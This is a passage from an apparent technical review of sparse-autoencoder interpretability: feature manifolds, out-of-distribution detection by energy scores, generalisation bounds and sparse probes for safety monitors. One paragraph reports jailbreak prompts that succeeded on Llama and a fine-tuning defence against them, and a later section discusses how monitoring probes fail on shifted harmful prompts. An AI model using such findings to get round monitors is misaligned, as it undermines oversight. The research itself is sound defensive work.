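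The last two steps, projecting and plotting, add another difficulty, because other concepts that overlap with the subspace spanned by the atoms can move the points around in it. For days and colours, Bhalla and colleagues found that projecting the original activations onto this subspace showed the continuous shape more faithfully than the SAE's partial reconstructions did. In that projection, the SAE only selects the subspace, and the shape comes from the model's activations.

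The weekday activations that Gupta and colleagues took from web text show how large this effect can be. Activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. Subtracting the shift shared by all seven days, which they measured by swapping the other six into the same text, reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii. This correction requires knowing the concept and its possible values. For a newly found group, a researcher knows neither, and could mistake a blurred set of clusters for a continuous surface.

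### From features to a mechanism

Gurnee and colleagues give the most complete example of going from features to a manifold, in a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters are already on the line, infer the maximum line length from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

Their dictionary was a crosscoder with 10 million features. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that learns features shared across layers. Ten of the features responded to the number of characters in the line. One fired between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. At most positions, two of the ten were active, which suggested that the features were approximating a curve. The researchers averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal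 components captured 95% of their variance. The ten features reproduced this curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's vector.

A linear probe predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so someone using only a probe might have concluded that the model stores the count along a straight line. Pairwise similarity is also a poor guide to whether atoms belong to the same manifold. Here, it was high between neighbouring atoms, negative between atoms further apart on the curve, and positive again beyond that.

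Two experiments link the six-dimensional subspace to the task. In the first, removing the subspace greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break but had little effect on other tokens. The researchers compared this with removing a random subspace of the same size. In the second, they took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and, within the six dimensions alone, replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for another count. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

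The curve also helped explain how the model decides when to break a line. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The dot product between the two is then large when the line is nearly full. This would not work if each quantity lay along a single direction, because the dot product would grow as either one increased. Several heads use different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the characters remaining. The model represents this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

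Gurnee and colleagues see the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. They found the mechanism through the features, but describing it as many separate features adds what they call a "complexity tax", which the curve reduces. Character count is an unusually favourable case, though, because anyone can calculate its true value at every token.

### Belief geometries

For many concepts there is no such value to check against. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) looked for cases where a model represents its uncertainty between a few hidden states, such as whether a text is in the first, second or third person. With three states, the possible probabilities form a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner and mixtures inside. Other researchers had found such shapes in small transformers trained on artificial sequences with known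 hidden states.

Levinson clustered the atoms of a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B into groups that each lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. A second autoencoder then fitted each group's contribution to the activations with a triangle or a shape with more corners. Thirteen groups passed the screening, compared with three when Levinson divided the atoms into random groups of the same sizes as a control. On a toy model with five known components, the method recovered all five, with an average $R^2$ of 0.61.

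The main test asked whether a position in the triangle predicts the next token better than the best single feature in the group. Five of the thirteen real groups passed, either near the corners or in the interior, and none of the three random groups did. (One caption in the paper mentions a random group that passed in the interior, but the figures in the table show none.)

Levinson concludes that the five groups are not merely tiling, but the test can't establish this. Suppose three features tile three states that never mix, and a token's log-probability is 0, 1 or 2 depending on the state. The position in the triangle identifies the state, so it predicts the value perfectly. The feature for the first state can only separate that state from the other two, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.75. The triangle position therefore predicts better near the corners even though the model represents no mixtures.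 A fairer comparison would use all of the group's features together.

The contrast with the random groups is weak too. With five of the sixteen groups passing, there would be a 29% chance that all three random ones fail even if they were no different from the rest. The steering results are also inconclusive. Only one real group, which seems to represent grammatical person, scored higher than the best random group (0.419 compared with 0.358), and a second language model could not reliably recognise text from its second-person corner. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and says that confirming them would require datasets with known positions in the triangle.

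### Architectures that start from the manifold

Bhalla and colleagues describe grouping features after training as "a workaround, not a solution", and Goodfire says it is developing architectures designed to find manifolds. Three published designs build more of the geometry into the autoencoder.

**Subspace-aware SAEs** replace each atom with a small group of directions. The encoder selects a few groups for each activation, and every direction in a selected group can be active without further penalty. Another term in the loss discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* motivates the design with a bound on ordinary SAEs. If a concept has $d$ dimensions and only $k < d$ atoms can be active at once, the number of atoms needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows at least as fast as

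$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}.$$

For a three-dimensional concept with one active atom, halving the error raises this bound fourfold. With two active atoms, the bound rises by about 40%, and with three, a total of three atoms is enough for a perfect reconstruction. The bound assumes that the concept fills a patch of the sphere in its subspace, which is true of a circle in a plane but not of a thin curve such as a helix or Haiku's representation of character count.

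In Mistral 7B, one group held the complete ring of months in calendar order. The top two groups for months accounted for 67% of the group activity on month names, while the top twelve features of an ordinary SAE accounted for 28% of its activity. A group has several directions, so some of that concentration follows from the design. The comparison on GPT-2 with matched budgets is more useful. There, the groups showed less absorption and a few of their coordinates predicted the members of a concept family more accurately, but reconstruction was worse.

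**Bilinear autoencoders** change what makes a unit fire. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use units of the form

$$z = x^\top W x = \sum_j \lambda_j (v_j \cdot x)^2,$$

where the directions $v_j$ and weights $\lambda_j$ come from the learned matrix $W$. With two perpendicular directions and weights of 1, a point on the unit circle gives $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$ at every angle. A single unit can therefore fire equally strongly on all seven days, and the projections onto $v_1$ and $v_2$ tell them apart. An ordinary SAE needs several features and a clustering step to get the same plane. Researchers can also work out the region in which a unit fires directly from its weights, without running any data through the model.

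Squaring discards the sign, so $x$ and $-x$ produce the same code. This removes the need for pairs of opposite atoms, but it merges two concepts if the model stores them in opposite directions. The autoencoder also reconstructs $xx^\top$, the products of the activation's coordinates, instead of the activation itself, so its error isn't directly comparable with an SAE's.

Dooms and colleagues report that combining several directions in one unit lowered this error on language models. Versions with different geometric assumptions learned different units but recovered the same subspace. The paper's hand-picked examples from Qwen 3.5 include a unit for years and one for places in the United States, though the places form scattered clusters rather than a smooth surface. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), an earlier paper on the approach, reports that most concepts looked linear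 but roughly half showed some additional nonlinear structure.

**VAEase** combines an SAE with a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder gives each unit a mean and a standard deviation $\sigma$ and then draws a random value $z$. A VAE fills the units it doesn't need with noise, for which $\sigma$ is about 1. The decoder usually learns to ignore those units on every input, so the set of useful units can't easily change from one activation to another. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, pass the decoder a modified value instead:

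$$\tilde{z}_j = (1 - \sigma_j)\, z_j .$$

A unit now outputs a value near zero unless it is needed, in which case $\sigma$ is near zero and the value passes through almost unchanged. Each activation can therefore use a different set of units, as in an SAE. The decoder can be a deep network that bends these coordinates into a curve. The number of active units can then match the manifold's intrinsic dimension, rather than depending on the embedding dimension as it does in an SAE with straight atoms.

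Lu and colleagues prove that when each data point lies on one of several manifolds, the best solution recovers those manifolds. The proof doesn't cover the additive model of Bhalla and colleagues, in which an activation is a sum of points from several manifolds. In experiments on language model activations, Lu and colleagues' method gave sparser codes than SAEs of the same capacity, without worse reconstruction. But with a nonlinear decoder, a unit no longer adds a fixed direction to the activation, so it is harder to interpret or steer with on its own.

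### When the concept is already known

If a researcher already knows the concept and can write prompts that vary it, PCA on those prompts is simpler than any of these methods. Bhalla and colleagues needed 99 prompts to find the shape for age and 150 for temperature, but 500 million tokens to train each SAE. PCA also doesn't require deciding which features belong together. None of the three architectures has a demonstrated advantage over PCA for a known concept, and PCA also finds the ring of months found in a subspace-aware SAE.

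Features can still help when the researcher has the right task but the wrong variable. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to explain line breaking with probes and interventions alone, to test whether they needed features, and made little progress. They later realised they had been probing for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. Using the features, they identified the separate counts, then recovered the curves with averaging and PCA.

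The same sequence would be a good test of the scientific-uncertainty group in Llama. Researchers could write sentences that differ only in the size of a measurement error, check whether PCA finds the same curve, and steer along it to see whether the model's wording becomes more or less certain.

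## Using feature counts and reconstruction error to flag unfamiliar inputs

Researchers can use an SAE without interpreting any of its features. An SAE learns to reconstruct ordinary activations with few features and little error, so an unfamiliar kind of activation should need more features, produce a larger error, or both. Suresh and colleagues therefore treat an SAE as a map of where a model's activations normally lie. If the map is good, it can flag an out-of-distribution input before the model starts to answer. The method relies on the full set of features, so it matters less that SAEs trained from different seeds learn different ones.

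### The energy score

Suresh and colleagues combine the two signs in an energy score:

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{s}\,\lVert x - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

The first term divides the reconstruction error by $s$, the median error on the SAE's training data. In the second term, $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which feature $i$ fires. Suppose an activation has twice the median error and two active features of strength 1, one that fires on 20% of training examples and one that fires on 0.1%. Its score is 2 + 1.39 + 6.91 = 10.3. The rare feature adds about five times as much as the common one. A feature that fires on more than half of the training examples would lower the score.

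The logarithm comes from information theory. The shortest code for whether feature $i$ fired has length $-\log p_i$ if it did and $-\log(1-p_i)$ if it didn't, and the logarithm in the score is the first length minus the second. If features fired independently and always at strength 1, the sum would measure how improbable the whole firing pattern is. Real strengths vary, so a common feature that fires strongly can add as much to the score as a rare one. For example, the 20% feature adds 6.93 at strength 5.

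The published averages suggest that dividing by $s$ fails to put the two terms on a similar scale. Clean text has a mean score of 527.9 in the small model described below. The error term is 1 for a typical activation, so unless a few activations have very large errors, nearly all of the score comes from the features.

A TopK SAE activates $k$ features whatever the input, so its feature count can't be used to flag unfamiliar text. Suresh and colleagues therefore use only SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. Unfamiliar text might still raise a TopK SAE's reconstruction error, activate rarer features, or have fewer features in common across its tokens.

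### Typos in a model that has never seen one

Suresh and colleagues first tested typos on their 25-million-parameter GPT-2 variant, since neither the model nor its SAEs had seen any in training. They made one change to each selected word in held-out stories, swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with a character from a nearby key, or changing the case of some letters. Every character is a token in this model and the changes preserve length, so the typos did not add tokens.

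At layer 6 of 8, the number of different features that fired over a story rose almost in proportion to the share of words with typos. When every word had a typo, the count was nearly 30% higher than for clean text.

The appendices compare the energy score with two other ways of telling clean stories from stories with typos. The first, Mahalanobis distance, doesn't require an SAE. It measures how far an activation is from the average activation, giving more weight to directions in which activations normally vary little. The second is the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which is high when probability is spread across many tokens.

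| Measure | AUC, typos in 20% of words | AUC, typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The energy score is the best of the three, but its lead over the Mahalanobis distance is modest for a method that requires training an SAE. The comparison also omits an obvious baseline, the model's own next-token loss. Entropy is a poor substitute for loss because the model can assign high probability to the wrong token. For example, if it strongly predicts "n" after "drago" and a different token follows, entropy is low even though the loss is high.

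Using the score in practice requires choosing a threshold. A threshold two standard deviations above the average for clean samples correctly classified 97.7% of clean samples and 99.8% of samples with typos in 80% of words. The best threshold depends on the shift, which a user won't know in advance.

The score also responds to style. Shakespeare averaged 600.4, more modern poetry 558.0, and stories with typos in half their words 568.7. By this measure, Shakespeare is further from the training data than those stories. That is reasonable for a model trained only on simple stories, but it means we can't tell from a high score what is unusual about a text.

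### Typos in exam questions

Suresh and colleagues next added typos to MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and to MMLU-CF, a version designed to exclude questions that models might have seen in training. Dashes in the table mark results that the researchers showed only in graphs or did not measure.

| Model and benchmark | No typos | Typos in 5% of words | Typos in 75% of words |
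|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 66.7% | 51.0% | – |
| GPT-4o mini, MMLU | 82.1% | 74.9% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano, MMLU | 91.3% | 86.5% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-CF | 53.7% | – | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, MMLU-CF | 65.3% | – | 59.5% |

Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell by almost 16 points with typos in 5% of words, a surprisingly large drop for two misspelt words in a 40-word question. On MMLU-CF, it fell by only 7.4 points with typos in 75% of words. Suresh and colleagues ran this second test to rule out memorisation as the sole explanation, and the fall in accuracy does rule it out. But the larger fall on MMLU suggests that memorisation contributed to the first result. A model that has memorised the answer to an exact string of words may fail to recall it when a few letters change. MMLU-CF is therefore the better guide to how much typos impair understanding.

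In Llama, the SAE at layer 19 had more active features as typos increased. On MMLU-CF, the number of active features rose by 10.2% when 75% of words contained typos.

### Choosing text for fine-tuning

The score might also help to select training data. Suresh and colleagues divided stories with typos into ten equal groups by energy and fine-tuned a copy of the small GPT-2 on each. They left the misspelt positions out of the loss so that the model would learn to read typos without learning to write them. With scores from layer 6, the copies trained on stories above the 70th percentile ended with a validation loss more than 3% lower than the copy trained on the lowest tenth. Copies trained on high-energy stories also needed only two-thirds as many steps to reach the lowest group's final loss.

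A random sample would be a better baseline than the lowest group, because it is the usual alternative to sorting. With typos in 80% of words, the best group's loss was only about 1% below the average of all ten groups. The best group was 3.2% better than the lowest when sorted by energy, compared with 1.9% for Mahalanobis distance and 0.3% for entropy. Suresh and colleagues conclude that energy selects better examples, but each percentage is relative to a different lowest group, so these figures don't show which method reached the lowest loss.

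At some layers the middle groups worked best. The gains in Llama were small, probably because it had already seen many typos in pretraining.

### Unfamiliar to the model or only to the SAE

A high energy score is direct evidence only that an activation is unusual for the SAE. In the toy experiment, the model and the SAE had the same training data, so the experiment can't separate text that is new to the SAE from text that is new to the model. Llama's SAE was trained on chatbot conversations, which are a small and unrepresentative sample of Llama's training data.

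In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, a second SAE trained on the first one's errors improved reconstruction on Russian text, chemistry and United Nations debates, while scores on general text changed by less than 1%. The language model stayed the same, so part of the original error came from gaps in the first SAE's dictionary. An energy score based on that SAE could therefore flag ordinary Russian as unfamiliar even if the language model handles it well.

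One possible remedy is to train the SAE on text that the model generates from only the start-of-text marker. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tried this on several models in *FaithfulSAE*. For Pythia 2.8B, two SAEs trained on such text from different seeds shared 29% of their features, compared with 13–22% for SAEs trained on instruction datasets, which are unfamiliar to a model without instruction training. But for the Llama and Gemma models, ordinary web text gave similar or better agreement. Cho and colleagues think that web text is varied enough to cover what these models learned in training. They did not test whether an SAE trained on a model's own text is better at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

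The same difficulty appears in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026), which reports active feature counts for code and random tokens in two models.

| Input | GPT-2 small, mean (standard deviation) | Gemma-2B, mean (standard deviation) | Gemma-2B, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web text | 52.0 (17.7) | 60.3 (16.5) | 237 |
| Code | 60.0 (19.3) | 64.3 (22.6) | 382 |
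| Random tokens | 78.9 (23.6) | 78.3 (93.7) | 3,840 |

The averages rise in the expected order, but the ranges overlap heavily. If the counts for GPT-2 are roughly normally distributed, a single count separates English from random tokens with an AUC of about 0.82, and English from code with an AUC of about 0.62. Gemma's average also rises on code, even though Google included code in its training data.

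Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal suggest flagging an input to Gemma when it activates more than 500 features. This rule would flag almost no English text, but it would miss at least 95% of random inputs, because their feature counts have a mean of 78.3 and a standard deviation of 93.7.

Activations can become sparser on unfamiliar inputs, so not every measure of activity rises. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a raw final-layer activation's squared length lies in its largest 10% of coordinates, without using an SAE. A larger share means a sparser activation. The share grew as mathematics problems became harder, as multiple-choice questions gained more wrong options, as prompts became longer, and when a prompt contradicted what the model had learned.

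This doesn't contradict the SAE results, because one kind of sparsity is measured over an activation's coordinates and the other over its SAE features. Suppose a dictionary has four atoms, (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). The activation (½, ½, ½, ½) has four non-zero coordinates but needs only one feature, while (1, 0, 0, 0) has one non-zero coordinate but needs all four features, each at strength ½. Jin and colleagues also found their effect mainly in the last layer, and only as an average over many inputs, while Suresh and colleagues used earlier layers. But Jin and colleagues attribute their result to training, which they think gives familiar inputs richer and more distributed representations. If the same were true of SAE features, unfamiliar inputs would activate fewer of them, so the direction of the effect needs checking for each model and layer.

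Retraining the SAE on data that includes misspelt text, while leaving Llama unchanged, would directly test whether the high scores for misspelt questions come from the SAE's training data or from Llama's difficulty with them. If the scores returned to normal while Llama kept getting the questions wrong, the high scores would have come from the SAE's training data.

### Typos add tokens

Llama's tokens can span several characters, unlike the toy model's, so a typo usually changes the number of tokens. *From Tokens to Words (2024)* gives an example in which "development" is one token but "develpoment" is four: "de", "vel", "p" and "oment". Typos of this kind split single-token words into two to five pieces. *Tokenization Falling Short (2024)* reports that typos lengthened MMLU questions roughly in proportion to their original length.

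A longer sequence activates more different features even if none of its tokens is unusual. If features fired independently on each of $T$ tokens, the expected number of different features would be

$$\sum_i \big(1 - (1-p_i)^T\big).$$

A feature that fires on one token in a thousand has a 9.5% chance of appearing in 100 tokens and a 13.9% chance of appearing in 150. Lengthening a text from 100 to 150 tokens therefore raises the expected number of such features in it by almost half.

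A 40-word question with one token per word grows to 100 tokens if 30 of the words get typos and each of those splits into three tokens. If the Llama experiment counted distinct features over the whole question, as the toy experiment did, the extra length alone could easily produce a 10.2% rise. Averaging the energy score over tokens removes the effect of length, but fragments such as "vel" may still score differently from whole words.

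In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) designed a control that would settle this. For each misspelt text, they made a correctly spelt version with the same number of tokens by forcing the tokenizer to split words in unusual places. If "youneg" is split into "you" and "neg", the control splits "young" into "y" and "oung". Any difference in feature counts between the two versions would come from the spelling. Suresh and colleagues did not run this control on Llama.

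Splitting text into unusual tokens can change a model's activations even when nothing is misspelled. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) gave OLMo-2 7B programming prompts with the same characters split into different tokens. This moved the last token's activation away from its usual position. The shift shrank during pretraining at most layers but did not disappear, and in the final layer it grew. Typos produced the same pattern. Nonstandard splits are out of distribution for a model trained on standard ones, so a higher feature count could be a real out-of-distribution effect caused by the splits rather than the misspelling.

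Splitting may also affect accuracy. *Broken Words, Broken Performance (2025)* proposes scores for how badly a tokenizer has broken up a text and tests whether they relate to a model's performance. Researchers could compare questions with equal scores to see whether feature counts still predict errors.

### Do the extra features cause the errors?

Suresh and colleagues call the extra features spurious and suggest that they may distract the model. In their MMLU results, feature counts rise as accuracy falls, but typos could cause both separately. A feature that was absent on the clean text also isn't necessarily spurious, because a feature that detects misspelling would correctly activate only on the misspelt text.

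Extra activity can even help. Tsuji and colleagues gave models dictionary definitions, asked for the defined word, and identified the 0.5% of MLP neurons that responded most specifically to typos, after accounting for extra tokens. They then set these neurons to zero. For Gemma 2 2B, on definitions that it got right when they were clean, accuracy was as follows:

| Neurons set to zero | Clean definitions | Definitions with one typo |
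|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 86% |
| random neurons | 98% | 87% |
| typo neurons | 84% | 73% |

The neurons that were more active on typos helped the model answer, both on text with typos and on clean text. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that these neurons process grammar or word structure in general. In the 9B and 27B models, more of them were active in the earliest layers when the model failed, and more were active in somewhat later layers when it succeeded. A count across all layers would therefore mix activity that accompanies failure with activity that accompanies recovery. The same could be true of SAE features, though they are not neurons.

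Suresh and colleagues come closest to a causal test by fine-tuning Llama to change its features. Successful jailbreak prompts had activated more features than failed ones. When they fine-tuned the model to make the successful prompts' features resemble those of failed prompts, most of the successful prompts stopped working.

They applied the same method to questions about passages transcribed by a speech recogniser, which contain errors such as misheard or split words. The fine-tuning moved the features for these transcripts towards the average for the clean passages.

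| Llama 3.1 8B | Faulty transcripts | Clean passages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| before fine-tuning | 49.5% | 60.0% | 10.5 points |
| after fine-tuning | 58.3% | 67.9% | 9.6 points |

Accuracy rose by almost nine points on the transcripts and almost eight on clean passages. If unusual features had been the main obstacle, correcting them should have raised accuracy much more on the transcripts than on the clean passages. Most of the gain seems to come from something that improves question answering in general.

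A more specific experiment would zero the extra features while Llama processes a misspelt question, then add the reconstruction error back. If those features interfere with its answers, accuracy should recover, and by more than it does after zeroing the same number of other features of similar strength.

### Comparing which features fire

A detector can also compare which features fire and ignore how many there are. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do this for image classifiers with a method called SAID. They train a TopK SAE at each of several layers and store the average code $\mu_{c,l}$ of the training images in each class $c$ at layer $l$. For a new image, they take the class $\hat{c}$ that the classifier predicts and compute

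$$S = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} \frac{z_l \cdot \mu_{\hat{c},l}}{\lVert z_l \rVert\, \lVert \mu_{\hat{c},l} \rVert},$$

where $L$ is the set of layers and $z_l$ is the image's code at layer $l$. A low score means that the image doesn't activate the features that its supposed class normally does. Suppose the average code for "dog" is (2, 1, 0). A faint dog with the code (1, 0.5, 0) scores 1, and an image with the code (1, 0, 2) scores 0.4. Both images have two active features, so a count could not tell them apart.

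Karmacharya and colleagues tested SAID on two classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They tested semantic shift with eight datasets of images from other classes, and covariate shift with corrupted, re-photographed or redrawn versions of ImageNet classes. SAID had the best average AUC on both kinds of shift for both classifiers. On semantic shift, it scored 0.924 for a vision transformer, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. For ResNet-50, an older kind of network, SAID scored 0.896, compared with 0.893 for the best other method.

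SAID's advantage comes mostly from images that look nothing like ImageNet. With the vision transformer, it scored 0.986 on handwritten digits, compared with 0.947 for the best alternative, but only tied with the best alternative at 0.726 on SSB-Hard, whose classes closely resemble those in ImageNet. With ResNet-50, SAID scored 0.643 on SSB-Hard, lower than the 0.725 reached by a method that uses only the classifier's largest output score.

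Some of SAID's performance also comes from using intermediate layers rather than from the SAEs. Corrupted images were easier to detect in earlier layers than in the last one. A nearest-neighbour method given raw activations from those layers improved even more than SAID did, though SAID remained ahead overall. The SAE codes were also not very sparse. SAID kept improving until about 448 of 2,048 features were active, while the transformer's activations have only 768 dimensions.

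The SAE's features can be used to describe the mismatch. Karmacharya and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the features and judge whether the most active ones fitted each image. It judged that these features fitted familiar images more often than unfamiliar ones, especially in later layers. This is more informative than a feature count because a user can see which features seem out of place.

SAID has not been tested on language models. It also needs a list of classes, which a sentiment classifier has but a model that writes open-ended text does not.

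### The Sparse Semantic Dimension

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use feature counts for a more ambitious purpose, which is to guarantee how well a model generalises. Learning theory gives upper bounds on a model's average loss on new text from the same source as a test sample. Bounds based on the number of parameters are usually useless for language models, because they allow a loss worse than random guessing. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replace the parameter count with a quantity based on $P$, the number of SAE features in use, out of a dictionary of $m$:

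$$\mathrm{SSD} = P \ln\frac{em}{P}.$$

SSD stands for Sparse Semantic Dimension. Leaving out a small final term, the bound on the average loss $R$ is

$$R \le \hat{R} + \hat{\varepsilon} + \eta B + B\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{SSD} + \ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Here $\hat{R}$ is the measured loss with the SAE inserted and only the $P$ features available, and $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is the average difference in loss that inserting the full SAE makes. $\eta$ is the share of inputs that need a feature outside the $P$, $B$ is the largest possible loss, $N$ is the number of test texts, and the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. The results for Gemma-2B, in bits per token, are:

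| Term | English | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with the SAE inserted | 6.39 | 18.78 |
| Difference that the SAE makes | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Features outside the pool | 0.12 | 1.67 |
| Complexity, from the SSD | 6.49 | 6.48 |
| Total, with the small final term | 13.60 | 27.17 |

The bound for English is below the 17.97 bits that random guessing would give, so it guarantees better performance than chance. But the SSD contributes little to the explanation. Gemma used 15,985 of the 16,384 features on English, which gives an SSD of about 16,379, close to the 16,384 that using every feature would give. The complexity term is also nearly the same for English and noise. The bound is 13.6 bits higher on noise, and 12.4 of those bits come from the model's higher loss.

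More seriously, the SSD is far too high when $P$ is close to $m$. It is an upper estimate of the logarithm of the number of ways to choose $P$ features from $m$. With only 399 features left out, the true logarithm is below 1,900, so the SSD overstates it more than eightfold. If the model used the whole dictionary, there would be only one way to choose and the logarithm would be zero. The SSD measures the information needed to specify a subset of features, which is different from the complexity of the model's representations.

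Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, is tighter than theirs when applied directly to the model's measured loss. With 70,000 test texts, it would be about 7 bits, only about 0.09 bits above that loss. They prefer their own bound because it links generalisation to the model's internal representations. That link would be more convincing if the SSD differed between models or texts that generalise differently. Neither bound is guaranteed to hold for text from a different source.

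The value in the second row of the table falls from 0.50 to 0.14 because the model predicts random tokens poorly with or without the SAE, so inserting the SAE barely changes the loss. A detector that measured reconstruction error by its effect on the output would therefore rate random tokens as more familiar than English. The energy score avoids this problem by measuring the distance between activations.

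### Predicting failures from geometry alone

The methods so far are for judging individual inputs or texts. A developer may instead want to predict which of several models will perform best on new data before seeing any of that data. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues try to do this for image classifiers in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026), using the models' activations on familiar images and no SAE.

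Chou and colleagues treat the activations for each class as a cloud of points and calculate two main quantities. The effective dimension is the number of dimensions in which a cloud varies, with more weight on the points that matter most for separating it from other classes. The effective utility is low when the network has compressed the clouds more than is needed to separate them. They interpret low values of both as overspecialisation, meaning that the network has kept only the few features its training classes required.

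The researchers first trained many networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The networks had similar accuracy on those classes, but linear probes on their activations differed in how well they classified images from new classes. Effective dimension and utility predicted this difference more consistently than accuracy on the original classes did. The researchers then compared pairs of publicly available ImageNet models with the same architecture. In each pair, the newer version had higher ImageNet accuracy. In the 126 comparisons where the two quantities gave a clear prediction of which version would do better on a new dataset, the prediction was right 73% of the time. Choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time.

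The predictions were poor for the two largest vision transformers, with one of nine correct for one model and four of nine for the other. If the models' size caused this, it would limit the method's use on modern models, but two models are too few to tell.

How well the method works also depends on the type of shift. When the classes stayed the same and the images had noise, blur or changed brightness, accuracy on clean images was the best predictor, and the link between compressed clouds and failure disappeared. Typos are closer to these corruptions than to new classes, so the results give little reason to expect the same quantities to predict which language model handles misspelt questions best.

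## How classifiers built on SAE features perform on shifted data

A detector can flag unfamiliar inputs, but a safety monitor also has to classify them correctly. The usual classifier is a linear probe, which in Gemma 2 9B learns a weight for each of the activation's 3,584 dimensions. With so many weights, it can easily pick up accidental correlations. If all the harmless prompts in the training data are questions and all the harmful ones are instructions, the probe may learn to detect questions, in which case it would misclassify a harmful question.

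SAE features might help classifiers handle shifted data. A sparse probe can use only a few features, so training should select those most closely connected to the label, such as features for violence or danger, and leave out weaker cues. This assumes that the dictionary has features for the concepts that matter, that these features fire on new data as they did in training, and that accidental cues are harder to express with a few features than real cues are.

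### When sparse rules provably transfer

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, work out conditions under which this kind of reasoning is valid. Suppose each input has $n$ features and the correct label depends on at most $k$ of them. A learner picks any rule that uses at most $k$ features and gets every training example right. With high probability, the rule's error rate is at most $\epsilon$ if the number of examples is at least about

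$$m \approx \frac{d + k \log n}{\epsilon},$$

leaving out constants and smaller factors. Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the rules on any $k$ features, which is the largest number of inputs that such rules can label in every possible way. The term $k \log n$ is the cost of searching for the right features.

The same guarantee holds on a new distribution as long as the features in the learned rule and the correct rule, at most $2k$ in total, have the same joint distribution as in training. The other features can change in any way.

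A classifier can fail on shifted data even when the features in the correct rule stay the same. Suppose the correct label depends only on a "harmful" feature, and a "French" feature is off throughout training. The rule "harmful or French, but not both" fits the training data perfectly but is wrong on every French prompt, even if harmful requests are just as common in French.

A more general version of the theorem lets the relevant features change somewhat. If no combination of them becomes more than ten times as common as it was in training, about ten times as many examples are enough. The theorem gives no guarantee when a combination that is common in the new data never occurred in training, so it doesn't cover compositional shift in the relevant features.

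The theorem is about features in general and does not show that an SAE supplies suitable ones. It also does not clearly favour SAE features over linear probes, because Aaronson and colleagues prove a similar result for rules that depend on a few directions, even if those directions involve every coordinate. By this measure, a linear probe is sparser than a probe on 16 features of a JumpReLU SAE, because it depends on one direction while the SAE probe depends on up to 16, one for each encoder row.

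If the sparse probe has an advantage, it is that it needs fewer examples. For 16 features from a dictionary of 131,072, $d + k \log n$ is about 206, compared with 3,585 for a linear probe on 3,584 dimensions. Both figures come from upper bounds, though, and a well-regularised linear probe may need far fewer examples than its bound.

Aaronson and colleagues illustrated the theory with US census data. They trained a classifier on people in California to predict who earned more than $50,000, then tested it on people in Texas. An L1 penalty controlled how many of the 711 columns the classifier used.

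| Columns used | Accuracy, held-out Californians | Accuracy, Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in California levelled off at around 100 columns, while accuracy in Texas peaked there and then fell. Sparsity may not be the whole explanation, because the L1 penalty also keeps the weights small. Texas accuracy fell by more than five points as the last 30 columns were added, but the penalty also became 200 times weaker over that range. The columns were a better starting point than an SAE dictionary, since most record facts such as age or occupation that mean the same thing in both states.

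### Harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B

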